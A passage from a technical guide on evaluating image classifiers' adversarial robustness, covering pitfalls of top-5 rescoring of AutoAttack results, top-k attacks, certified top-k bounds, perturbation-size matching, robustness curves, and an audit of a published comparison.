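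The C&W loss drops to zero as soon as the target class leads, so from then on the attack only shrinks the perturbation. PGD keeps raising the cross-entropy loss until its steps run out, which continues to lower the true class. PGD also uses much larger perturbations, with an average ℓ2 length of about 14 in the paper's targeted tests, compared with about 0.5 for the long C&W search. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

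Top-5 accuracy under PGD depends on when the attack stops. If it stops at the first misclassified point, the true class usually ranks second, but if it runs every step and keeps the last point, the true class often ranks much lower. Both versions give the same top-1 accuracy, so a paper that rescores PGD images at top-5 should state which one it used.

### Rescoring AutoAttack's images

AutoAttack has a further complication, because its code doesn't attack every image. It first classifies the unmodified images and then attacks only those that the model gets right at top-1. The set of images that the program hands back is therefore a mixture:

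- Images that the model already got wrong at top-1 come back unmodified.
- Images on which an attack succeeded come back perturbed.
- Images that survived all four attacks also come back unmodified.

Many images in the first group have their true class in second to fifth place. A tester who rescores the whole set at top-5 counts them as successes, although no attack has touched them. Let C₁ and C₅ be the clean top-1 and top-5 accuracies, R₁ the top-1 accuracy under AutoAttack, and q the share of successfully attacked images whose true class is still in the top five. The rescored accuracy is then

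$$R_1 + (C_5 - C_1) + q\,(C_1 - R_1).$$

The middle term depends only on clean accuracy, so when AutoAttack reduces a network's top-1 accuracy to 0%, this term sets a minimum score that no top-1 attack can lower.

The minimum rescored top-5 accuracy can be large. *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang, 2019) reports clean accuracies of 72.52% at top-1 and 91.36% at top-5 for an ordinary VGG16 network on 5,000 ImageNet images. If AutoAttack reduced this network's top-1 accuracy to zero, its rescored top-5 accuracy would still be at least 18.84%. If 87% of the attacked images also kept their true class in the top five, as with the long C&W search, the score would be about 82%. When Lin and colleagues ran PGD to remove the true class from the top five, top-5 accuracy fell to 0.96% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

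The value of q depends on which of AutoAttack's attacks succeeded first, since the program stores that attack's image and doesn't run the remaining attacks on it. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs first and keeps raising the loss after the first error, so it tends to push the true class well down the ranking. The later attacks are less suitable for top-5 scoring because FAB's images lie close to the boundary between the true class and one other, and Square Attack stops changing an image once it is misclassified.

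The targeted DLR loss can even work against a top-5 attack. The loss is negative until the target class overtakes the true class, so until then a larger denominator raises it. The denominator grows when the third- and fourth-highest logits fall, so the attack can increase the loss by lowering those two logits, which a top-5 attack would need to raise.

A model that resists the cross-entropy attack without being truly robust can thus get an undeservedly high top-5 score. The later attacks decided the result for only 0.7% of the images on the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, but for almost 30% on one of the models by Wang and Zhang. An ImageNet model with the same weakness would have many stored images in which the true class scores only slightly below the top class.

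AutoAttack can also run each attack separately. A tester could then count an image as top-5 correct only if the true class is among the classifier's top five predictions for all four stored versions. The score then no longer depends on the order of the attacks, but AutoAttack still skips every image that the classifier got wrong at top-1 before any attack.

### Two models that swap places

The following example shows how rescoring can reverse a ranking. Each column divides 100 images into groups:

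| Group of images | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Still correct at top-1 after AutoAttack | 50 | 45 |
| Attack succeeded, true class still in top 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Attack succeeded, true class outside top 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong at top-1 before the attack, true class in top 5 | 17 | 23 |
| True class outside top 5 before the attack | 8 | 7 |

Model E leads model F at top-1, 50% to 45%. Rescoring at top-5 puts model F ahead, 88% to 72%. Model E gains 5 points from attacks that left the true class in the top five and 17 from images that AutoAttack never attacked, while model F gains 20 and 23. The attacked images therefore account for 15 points of the 21-point shift toward model F, and the images never attacked account for the other 6.

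Suppose the tester then runs a top-5 attack on every image whose true class starts in the top five, and top-5 accuracy falls to 62% for model E and 58% for model F. Model E leads again, so model F's 16-point advantage came from the choice of attack. Model F could also have kept its lead, since some models do keep the true class near the top under any allowed perturbation. The tester can't identify those models from rescored images.

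In a noise test, one model can have higher top-1 accuracy while another has higher top-5 accuracy, and both comparisons are correct. For example, a model that ranks the true class first on 60% of noisy images and second to fifth on another 10% scores 60% at top-1 and 70% at top-5. A second model that ranks it first on 55% and second to fifth on another 35% scores 55% and 90%.

### Building a top-5 attack

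The most direct change is to replace the loss with the negative of the top-k margin:

$$L_k = z_{(k)} - z_y.$$

This loss is positive exactly when the true class is outside the top k. With k = 1, it is the CW loss used for PGD. With k = 5, the attack raises the score of the fifth-highest wrong class relative to the true class, and which class that is can change from step to step.

Cross-entropy can be a poor loss for attacking top-5 accuracy, because its gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. Once one wrong class has nearly all the probability, further steps mostly widen its lead over the true class and do little to raise the four other classes that must also outrank the true class. *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (Zhang, 2022) criticises the common losses for favouring how quickly an attack fools the network over how strong it is, and proposes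 a normalised cross-entropy loss that aims to push the true class further down the ranking.

Zhang and Wu's own attack has the stricter goal of putting k chosen classes in the top k places in a chosen order, and their version of the C&W loss adds up k separate conditions to do this. That suits an attacker who wants a particular list of labels. It is unnecessarily hard for measuring top-5 accuracy, because any five wrong classes in any order would do, and each failed attack raises the measured accuracy.

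To adapt AutoAttack, a tester would have to make four changes:

1. Attack every image whose true class is in the top five, not just those that are correct at top-1.
2. Count an attack as successful only when the true class leaves the top five, both in the main program and inside each attack.
3. Use the top-5 margin as the loss in Auto-PGD and Square Attack.
4. Replace FAB, or change it to aim at several boundaries at once.

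AutoAttack with a changed success rule is no longer the standard attack, so its scores can't be compared with those on RobustBench. Changing the rule can affect scores a great deal even at top-1. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed it for models with random outputs, judging each candidate image over 20 evaluations instead of one. The attack's success rate rose by up to 10 points for some of these models.

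### Aiming at several boundaries

*Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) gives an example of the fourth change. It extends DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundaries between classes as flat and steps towards the nearest one. The extended version, kFool, works with the k nearest boundaries. It finds the direction straight to each one, scales all k directions to length 1 and moves along their sum. With two boundaries, the sum bisects the angle between the two directions. The attack then recalculates the boundaries and repeats until the class has left the top k.

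The table gives the results for an ordinary ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The paper follows the class that the network originally predicted, whether or not it was the true one:

| Attack | Predicted class loses first place | Predicted class leaves top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 89.2% | 43.7% |
| kFool, k = 3 | 100% | 5.0% |
| kFool, k = 5 | 100% | 99.6% |

DeepFool succeeds on every image at top-1 and on none at top-5. FAB also looks for the nearest boundary, so its images probably behave similarly. In the third row, kFool with k = 3 rarely moves the class below fifth place, so an attack built for one value of k is a poor test of robustness at another.

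DeepFool and kFool have no fixed perturbation budget and continue until they succeed, so these percentages are not robust accuracies. The size of the perturbation is more informative. On ImageNet, kFool with k = 5 needed an ℓ2 perturbation about 2.5 times as large as DeepFool's, relative to the image. Removing a class from an ordinary network's top five is therefore harder than removing it from first place, but still takes only a small change.

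Top-k attacks, like other attacks, can miss adversarial examples that exist. Tursynbek and colleagues also tested top-k versions of PGD and C&W. On CIFAR-10 with k = 3, PGD succeeded on 50% of images and kFool on 99.4%, even though PGD's perturbations were about six times as long. Testing with PGD alone would have greatly overestimated this network's top-3 robustness. C&W also succeeded on 99.4% of images, with perturbations about half as long as kFool's, but it took 30 seconds per image, compared with half a second for kFool.

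Tursynbek and colleagues also ran kFool on adversarially trained ImageNet models. Although these models had been trained only against top-1 attacks, kFool needed larger perturbations to fool them at k = 5 as well.

### Weak attacks mislead more as k grows

Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, compared two black-box attacks at several values of k. One is Square Attack with the top-k margin as its loss. The other, their own GSBA^K, estimates a gradient from the changes in the model's output when it adds small amounts of low-frequency noise, then follows the decision boundary in search of a smaller perturbation. They tested both on 1,000 ImageNet images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly. The table shows the share of images that survived 30,000 queries:

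| Attack goal | Square Attack, ℓ2 budget 1 | GSBA^K, ℓ2 budget 1 | Square Attack, ℓ2 budget 2 | GSBA^K, ℓ2 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave top 1 | 23.9% | 12.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Leave top 2 | 44.6% | 25.2% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Leave top 3 | 55.5% | 32.2% | 27.7% | 6.1% |
| Leave top 4 | 70.0% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 7.4% |

Survival rises with k under both attacks, and the gap between them widens from 12 points at top-1 to 31 at top-4 with the smaller budget. A tester who judged this network's top-4 accuracy by Square Attack alone would overestimate it by at least 31 points. With only 1,000 queries and a budget of 4, however, Square Attack was stronger than GSBA^K at every k from 1 to 4.

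The gap probably widens because a harder goal leaves fewer points in the allowed region that count as a success. An attack that finds most top-1 errors may therefore miss many of the rarer top-4 errors. Measuring top-5 accuracy thus requires a stronger attack than measuring top-1 accuracy, and testers should apply the same checks for failed attacks.

Top-5 scoring slightly changes one of those checks, the uniform-grey test at ε = 0.5. The model returns the same five classes for every image, so if each class has equally many test images, worst-case accuracy can be at most 50% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet, five times the top-1 limits.

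### Certified top-5 accuracy

A certificate gives a lower bound on W₅. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived one for smoothed classifiers in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*. A base network classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of level σ added, and the smoothed classifier returns the k most frequent classes.

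Let p be the probability that the base network picks the true class on a noisy copy. Take the k most likely wrong classes, and let s_t be the total probability of the t least likely among them. The true class stays in the top k under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R, where R solves

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1\le t\le k}\;\frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_t)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

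The left side is the lowest probability to which a perturbation of length R can reduce the true class. On the right, Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ) is the highest total probability that the t weakest rivals can reach. The true class drops out of the top k only if all k rivals, including the weakest t, have higher probabilities. At least one of those t rivals has a probability no higher than their average, so the true class stays in the top k if, for some t, its lowest possible probability is above their highest possible average.

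For example, let σ = 0.5 and p = 0.40, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 for the five strongest rivals. At top-1, only the strongest rival matters, and R is 0.07. At top-5, the best bound comes from t = 3. The three weakest of these rivals total 0.15, and R is about 0.41, six times the top-1 value. R is larger at top-5 because the other four rivals' probabilities would have to rise much further than the strongest rival's.

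In practice, p and the rivals' probabilities are unknown, so Jia and colleagues estimated bounds on them from 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate for each image. With σ = 0.5, they certified these shares of images against ℓ2 perturbations shorter than 0.5:

| Dataset | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | — |
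| ImageNet | 46.6% | — | 57.8% | 62.8% |

Apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate, no attack with that budget could reduce the ImageNet classifier's top-5 accuracy below 62.8% on the tested images. If an attack appeared to do so, the tester should look for a mistake in the code or the budget. The guarantee covers only ℓ2 attacks on the smoothed classifier, not attacks on the ResNet-50 inside it. A tester therefore can't compare the 62.8% with an AutoAttack score for an ordinary network, or with any score at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

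### Noise accuracy at top-1 and top-5

Gaussian noise is not chosen to push the true class below a particular rank, so the same noisy images give unbiased estimates of both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. It is best to save the rank of the true class for every noisy image so the tester can calculate top-k accuracy for any k later.

The two readings can still give different impressions of the same improvement. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned an ImageNet transformer on blurred or noisy photographs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. (Despite the title, the training used random corruptions and no attacks.) These are their results for blur:

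| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the strongest blur | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| Gain in points | 10.4 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Reduction in errors | 30% | 49% | 53% |

Gao and colleagues found the same order of gains for noise, with the largest at top-1. They conclude that the models have similar top-5 and top-10 accuracy and that fine-tuning mainly increases their confidence in the right class. But the last row, calculated from their figures, shows that fine-tuning removed about half of the top-5 errors and less than a third of the top-1 errors. The gain in points is smaller at top-5 mostly because the original model made fewer top-5 errors.

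For the same reason, mild noise separates models poorly at top-5, where most score close to 100%. Comparing models by top-5 accuracy under noise therefore needs a higher σ than comparing them by top-1.

The number of classes matters too. Random guessing scores 0.5% at top-5 on ImageNet, 5% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on CIFAR-10, so a CIFAR-10 model with 60% top-5 accuracy in strong noise is only slightly better than chance. An attack searches for failures, so it can push the score far below chance, as kFool did on the ResNet-20.

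### When top-5 accuracy is worth reporting

Lin and colleagues call top-5 accuracy the more reasonable measure on ImageNet because many of its classes are easy to confuse and some photographs show more than one class. If a picture contains both a desk and a laptop but only "desk" counts as correct, a top-1 error may not be a real mistake. Tursynbek and colleagues add that search engines and commercial image-labelling services show users several labels, so an attacker would have to remove the correct label from the list.

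These are good reasons to measure top-5 accuracy with a top-5 attack, but they don't justify rescoring the images from a top-1 attack. Top-5 scoring also doesn't distinguish a harmless confusion from a serious one. Given a picture of a beagle, a model that ranks "teapot" first and "beagle" fifth gets the same credit as one that ranks "English foxhound" first and "beagle" second. If a system acts only on the first label, top-1 accuracy is the relevant figure.

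Top-5 scoring can hide a large drop in top-1 accuracy, as Lin and colleagues' test of their own defence shows. The defence averages the network's output over many points near the image. On images from the top-5 PGD attack, the defended network's top-5 accuracy was 90.14%, one point below its top-5 accuracy on clean images. Its top-1 accuracy fell from 71.90% on clean images to 31.72% on the attacked ones. The 90.14% does not measure the defence's worst-case robustness, because the attack was run on the undefended network.

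For ranking models that AutoAttack reduces to almost zero top-1 accuracy, a smaller perturbation budget is better than top-5 scoring, as with the survey of 326 models. Top-5 scoring can give these models scores above zero, but a proper top-5 attack can reduce them to almost zero as well, as it did the VGG16. A clearly positive score for such a model may come from rescoring, and then it partly reflects the gap between clean top-5 and top-1 accuracy. That gap can favour the worse classifier. A model with clean top-1 and top-5 accuracies of 57% and 79% has a gap of 22 points, while a better one with 76% and 93% has a gap of 17.

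A comparison should use the same k for every test and model. One published study, audited in the next section, did not do this. Top-1 accuracy is the safer default because AutoAttack and RobustBench both use it. If a paper also reports top-5 accuracy under attack, it should state what counted as a successful attack and whether the attack ran on images the model had already misclassified at top-1.

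## Matching perturbation sizes and auditing a published comparison

Comparing PGD, AutoAttack and Gaussian noise requires a perturbation size for each test, but the attacks' ε and the noise's σ are on different scales. Their perturbations can be compared by ℓ2 length, although tests with equal ℓ2 lengths are far from equally hard.

### The ℓ2 length of each perturbation

An ℓ∞ perturbation is longest when every value changes by the full ε, which gives a length of ε√n for an image with n values. Noise has a typical length of σ√n before clipping. The square root is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image:

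| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 1/255 | at most 0.22 | at most 1.52 |
| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 4/255 | at most 0.87 | at most 6.09 |
| ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 | at most 1.74 | at most 12.2 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 2.77 | 19.4 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 5.54 | 38.8 |
| Noise, σ = 0.4 | 22.2 | 155 |

Even the weakest noise in the table has a larger ℓ2 norm than the strongest attack. Noise with the same ℓ2 norm as a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has σ = 8/255, or 0.031, at any image size. A fixed ℓ2 budget corresponds to a smaller σ on larger images. The usual ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet match noise with σ of only 0.009 and 0.008, respectively.

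Dividing the ℓ2 length by √n removes the effect of image size. Dong and colleagues did this because their ImageNet models took inputs of different sizes. On that scale, Gaussian noise has size σ and an ℓ∞ perturbation has size at most ε. Their ImageNet budget of √0.001, or 0.0316, is therefore slightly larger than a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255, or 0.0314.

### What equal length makes comparable

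Two perturbations of equal length have the same root-mean-square change per pixel value, but the tests can still cover different regions. With Gaussian noise of σ = 8/255, about 32% of the values change by more than 8/255, so the noisy image lies outside the region searched by an attack that may change each value by at most 8/255.

Uniform noise between −ε and ε stays within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, and noise with an ℓ2 length of at most ε stays within an ℓ2 budget of ε. A classifier that is correct on an image under every allowed perturbation is therefore also correct on every noisy copy of it. This means true worst-case accuracy can't exceed accuracy under such noise on the same images. If the measured robust accuracy is higher, the attack has missed errors.

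Clipping makes it harder to give noise an exact length, because it shortens the noise by a different amount for each image. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, solve this without trial and error. Their method finds the factor η by which to multiply a noise vector δ so that the change has length ε after clipping. If r_i is the room that pixel value i has left in the direction of its noise, the condition is

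$$\sum_i \min\big(\eta^2\delta_i^2,\; r_i^2\big) = \varepsilon^2 .$$

The left side is piecewise linear in η². The algorithm sorts the pixel values by the η² at which each reaches its limit, finds the linear piece that contains ε² and solves for η there. For example, an image with values (0.5, 0.9) might receive noise of (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. The second value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping cuts the length to 0.32. Solving 0.09η² + 0.01 = 0.25 gives η = 1.63, and the clipped change becomes (0.49, 0.10), which restores the length to 0.5. The tester should call this fixed-length noise, since the effective σ differs between images.

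Tests that use perturbations of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a linear classifier with n input dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √n times as long as the most harmful one to change the decision. The result extends to non-linear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. The factor is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet, so noise of the same length as a typical attack will leave most models close to their clean accuracy. The factor falls to about 10 if an attacker can choose the worst direction within a random subspace with just 1% of the dimensions.

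Making the noise √n times as long wouldn't equalise the tests either. The factor assumes a nearly flat boundary, and models differ in how far their boundaries are from flat. It is better to choose σ so that the noise test separates the models, and report its results on their own scale.

The same σ is also a different test at different resolutions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* takes up an argument that it credits to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

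 averaging neighbouring pixel values cancels much of the noise. Shrinking a 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32 averages blocks of 49 values, which cuts σ from 0.35 to 0.05. It gives no such protection from an ℓ∞ attacker, who can move all 49 values the same way. The first of these papers, from 2020, calls the argument artificial, because people mostly use large images for tasks that need the detail. The second, from 2019, concerns certified classifiers, but the averaging applies to any noise test. A σ of 0.1 on ImageNet is therefore not the same test as a σ of 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

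### Robustness curves can cross

The choice of ε can decide which model wins even when the attack stays the same. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε for this reason. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then measured such curves with PGD for small CIFAR-10 networks. The table converts their error rates to accuracy:

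| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last of the four robust methods at 8/255. At 8/255 it is only one point behind the next-lowest method, which is too little to matter, but its 19-point gap to the KW network is large enough to matter. Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals have no general limit. For any two separate finite sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

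In a check of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single perturbation budget. That budget is often the one used in training, which can make the model look more robust than it is. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the curves of two networks changed slope at about the training budget. Training may have moved the decision boundary only just past that distance.

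If two models' robustness curves cross, the crossing matters only if it happens at perturbation budgets relevant to the comparison. Dong and colleagues found that a TRADES model beat an ordinary adversarially trained one at ε = 0.05 and lost to it at 0.15, but 0.15 is almost five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

The data set limits which budgets make sense. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes, which was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. They expect a conflict between accuracy and robustness once ε reaches that distance. Half that distance is enough, because the midpoint between the two images is then within ε of both and can't have two correct labels. This puts the limit at about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 9/255 for the traffic signs, so a budget of 8/255 is moderate for CIFAR-10 and close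 to impossible for some of the traffic sign images.

### How rankings under AutoAttack move with ε

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size ε for 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images per model. They ran several attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and kept the smallest one found for each image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which that perturbation is larger than ε, so the perturbation sizes give the whole curve. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so they ran it at ten values of ε.

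The AutoAttack ranking itself changed a lot across the range of perturbation budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Every curve starts at the model's clean accuracy and ends at zero. Near the start, the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy, and near the end a few images can move a model several places. But some changes in ranking are large and happen at moderate budgets, as in two of their examples. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues (2023) scores 71.1% and one by Maini and colleagues (2020) scores 58.9%, but the order reverses at larger budgets. On ImageNet, a model by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues scores 53.9% at 4/255, ahead of one by Chen and Lee at 45.2%, but falls behind at larger budgets.

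### Ranking models by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to avoid choosing one ε. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under a "defence frontier":

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_{\text{frontier}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

Here ρ_f is the robust accuracy of model f. The frontier belongs to an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the pool, and ε_max is the budget at which its accuracy reaches zero. The table compares the index with AutoAttack accuracy at the usual budget, with ranks in brackets:

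| Model | Test | AutoAttack accuracy | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rade, trained against ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 77.1% (1st) | 82.0% (1st) |
| Wang, trained against ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.1% (4th) | 59.5% (8th) |
| Jiang, trained against ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 62.2% (14th) | 73.9% (3rd) |
| Maini, trained against all three | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 58.9% (16th) | 60.4% (7th) |
| Rodriguez-Munoz | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 53.9% (1st) | 75.0% (4th) |
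| Singh, model I9 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 53.8% (2nd) | 83.9% (1st) |
| Chen | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 45.2% (6th) | 74.1% (5th) |

The first two ImageNet models in the table differ by one image at 4/255 and by almost nine points on the index. The two measures still rank the ten ImageNet models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

The index still depends on which values of ε it covers. The area under a curve equals the average distance from an image to its nearest known error, counting misclassified images as zero. A few very robust images can therefore make up for many fragile ones. Suppose model G misclassifies half its images unperturbed and has a distance of 24/255 on the rest, while model H has a distance of 10/255 on every image. At 8/255, model H scores 100% and model G scores 50%. But model G has the higher index, 0.71 to 0.59, because its average distance is 12/255 and model H's is 10/255.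 If only budgets up to 8/255 matter, the tester should compare the areas up to that point, which puts model H ahead.

A model's score also depends on the other models in the pool. Adding a very robust model raises the frontier and lowers the other models' scores, so scores from different pools aren't comparable. The existing models stay in the same order because their scores share a denominator.

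A more serious limit, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, is that all their attacks use gradients. A model with masked gradients could get a long average distance that overstates its robustness. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was also stronger than their largest set of attacks, by an average of 0.2 points over 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks. The curves are a good addition to an AutoAttack score but don't replace it.

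### Dividing by clean accuracy

Relative accuracy is accuracy under perturbation divided by clean accuracy. For an attack, it is the share of correctly classified images that survive. It can reverse an order:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model I | 80% | 48% | 0.60 |
| Model J | 60% | 39% | 0.65 |

Model I classifies more images correctly both before and after the attack, yet model J has the higher relative accuracy. This happens whenever the ratio of the two models' robust accuracies is closer to 1 than the ratio of their clean accuracies. Here the robust ratio is 0.81 and the clean ratio is 0.75.

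Dong and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a certified one with perturbations built on a substitute model. The ordinary network scored 73.3% under attack and the certified one 55.3%. Dividing by their clean accuracies of 92.6% and 66.3% gives relative accuracies of 0.79 and 0.83, so the certified network has the higher relative accuracy even though its accuracy under attack was 18 percentage points lower.

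Relative accuracy can even rise when a model gets worse. If model I misclassified another 10% of the clean images, all of them ones the attack already succeeds on, its robust accuracy would stay at 48% and its relative accuracy would rise to 0.69. A model that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has a relative accuracy of 1.

Relative accuracy is useful for measuring how much of its performance a model loses, but someone choosing a model usually needs to know how often it will be right. A paper should therefore report clean and perturbed accuracy next to any ratio.

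### A study that compared all three tests

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, ran PGD, AutoAttack and Gaussian noise on several families of image classifiers. They wanted to know whether a network's effective dimensionality predicts its robustness. Effective dimensionality estimates how many directions in the space of a network's weights the data have determined:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}.$$

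The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and z is a positive constant. Each eigenvalue adds almost 1 to the sum if it is much larger than z, and almost 0 if it is much smaller. With z = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1 give a sum of 1.99, or about two directions.

On ImageNet they tested ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 classifiers in several sizes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they tested 19 networks per data set from the ResNet, MobileNetV2, RepVGG, ShuffleNetV2 and VGG families. They divided each score by clean accuracy, and their main figure plots the result against effective dimensionality:

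| Test | Strengths | Accuracy in the main figure |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | ε = 1/255, 2/255, …, 8/255 | Top-1 |
| AutoAttack | The same | Top-5 |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.40 | Top-1 |

Networks with a lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy under all three tests. Khachaturov and Mullins call the relationship nearly linear. The trend was clearest under Gaussian noise. The ImageNet ResNets and the CIFAR VGG networks were the main exceptions under AutoAttack, and some VGG networks also went against the trend under PGD.

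A second experiment compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets. Effective dimensionality fell on average by 19% to 24% with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training, and by 29% to 31% when training also used extra data. A drop of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points in relative accuracy.

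### Which conclusions survive

The finding that robust training lowers effective dimensionality holds up best, because it doesn't depend on any attack score. The link between effective dimensionality and robustness in that experiment is less certain. With outliers removed, a straight line explained at least 73% of the variation for each architecture, but adversarial training changes both quantities. If the ordinary networks form one cluster and the adversarially trained ones another, a line through both will fit well even if the two quantities are unrelated within each cluster.

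The noise trend also holds as a correlation, since every network was tested at the same noise levels and scored on top-1 accuracy. Clean accuracy might explain it, though. The ImageNet-C figures given earlier imply that a ResNet-18 keeps 33% of its clean accuracy in Gaussian noise and the more accurate ResNet-50 keeps 38%, so dividing by clean accuracy doesn't remove the more accurate network's advantage. In most of the families here, the larger networks also had lower effective dimensionality.

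The PGD trend is weaker evidence because the networks in the main figure appear to have had no adversarial training, and such networks rarely have any real robustness at these budgets. Risse and colleagues tested a small network of this kind, which had 1% accuracy at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. If the networks in the figure behave similarly, their true accuracy under attack is close to zero at five of the eight budgets, and PGD may simply have failed on any network that scores much higher.

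The AutoAttack panels compare the networks on that particular top-5 score, but they show worst-case robustness only if the attack tried to push the true class out of the top five. If the study rescored images from the standard attack, the score includes images that the attack left unchanged because their top-1 prediction was already wrong. For the two models at the end of the previous section (clean top-1 and top-5 accuracies of 57% and 79% for one, 76% and 93% for the other), those images alone would give relative top-5 accuracies of 0.28 and 0.18, even if neither model had any top-1 robustness. This raises the less accurate network's score more, so it probably didn't create the reported trend and may have weakened it.

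Comparisons between the panels do not survive:

- A higher score under AutoAttack than under PGD would say nothing about which attack is stronger, because one panel uses top-5 accuracy and the other top-1.
- A steeper or flatter trend under AutoAttack could come from the scoring instead of the attack.
- The noise and attack panels don't match in size. At the same position on the two grids, the noise before clipping is at least 12.75 times as long as the attack's perturbation, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet alike.

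Agreement between the three panels is also weaker support than it would be if each panel used different networks. Anything else that varies with effective dimensionality, such as clean accuracy, would affect all three. Khachaturov and Mullins say that their results don't establish a cause.

### What the paper leaves unstated

The most important omission is the clean baseline for the AutoAttack panels. Dividing top-5 accuracy under attack by top-5 clean accuracy gives a ratio that is easy to interpret. Using top-1 clean accuracy instead would raise the example's minimum scores from 0.28 and 0.18 to 0.39 and 0.22, and would allow scores above 1 at small budgets.

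Khachaturov and Mullins don't explain why they used top-5 accuracy only for AutoAttack. Top-1 accuracy may have been too close to zero to show differences, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

The paper also omits these details:

- whether AutoAttack aimed at top-1 or top-5 errors
- PGD's loss, step size, number of steps and restarts
- the number of test images and of noise draws per image
- whether the noisy images were clipped
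- the value of z
- the attack and budget behind the adversarial-training plot

The list of ImageNet models includes the smallest YOLOv8 network twice, and one entry was presumably meant to be another size. The formal definition of an attack compares the new prediction with the network's original one, but the results are described as accuracy, which is normally measured against the true class.

### How to rerun the comparison

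A rerun could keep the same networks and answer the original question with a few changes:

1. Use the same test images for all three tests and save the logits for every image, including the clean ones.
2. Score everything at top-1. If top-5 results are also of interest, run a top-5 attack and divide by top-5 clean accuracy.
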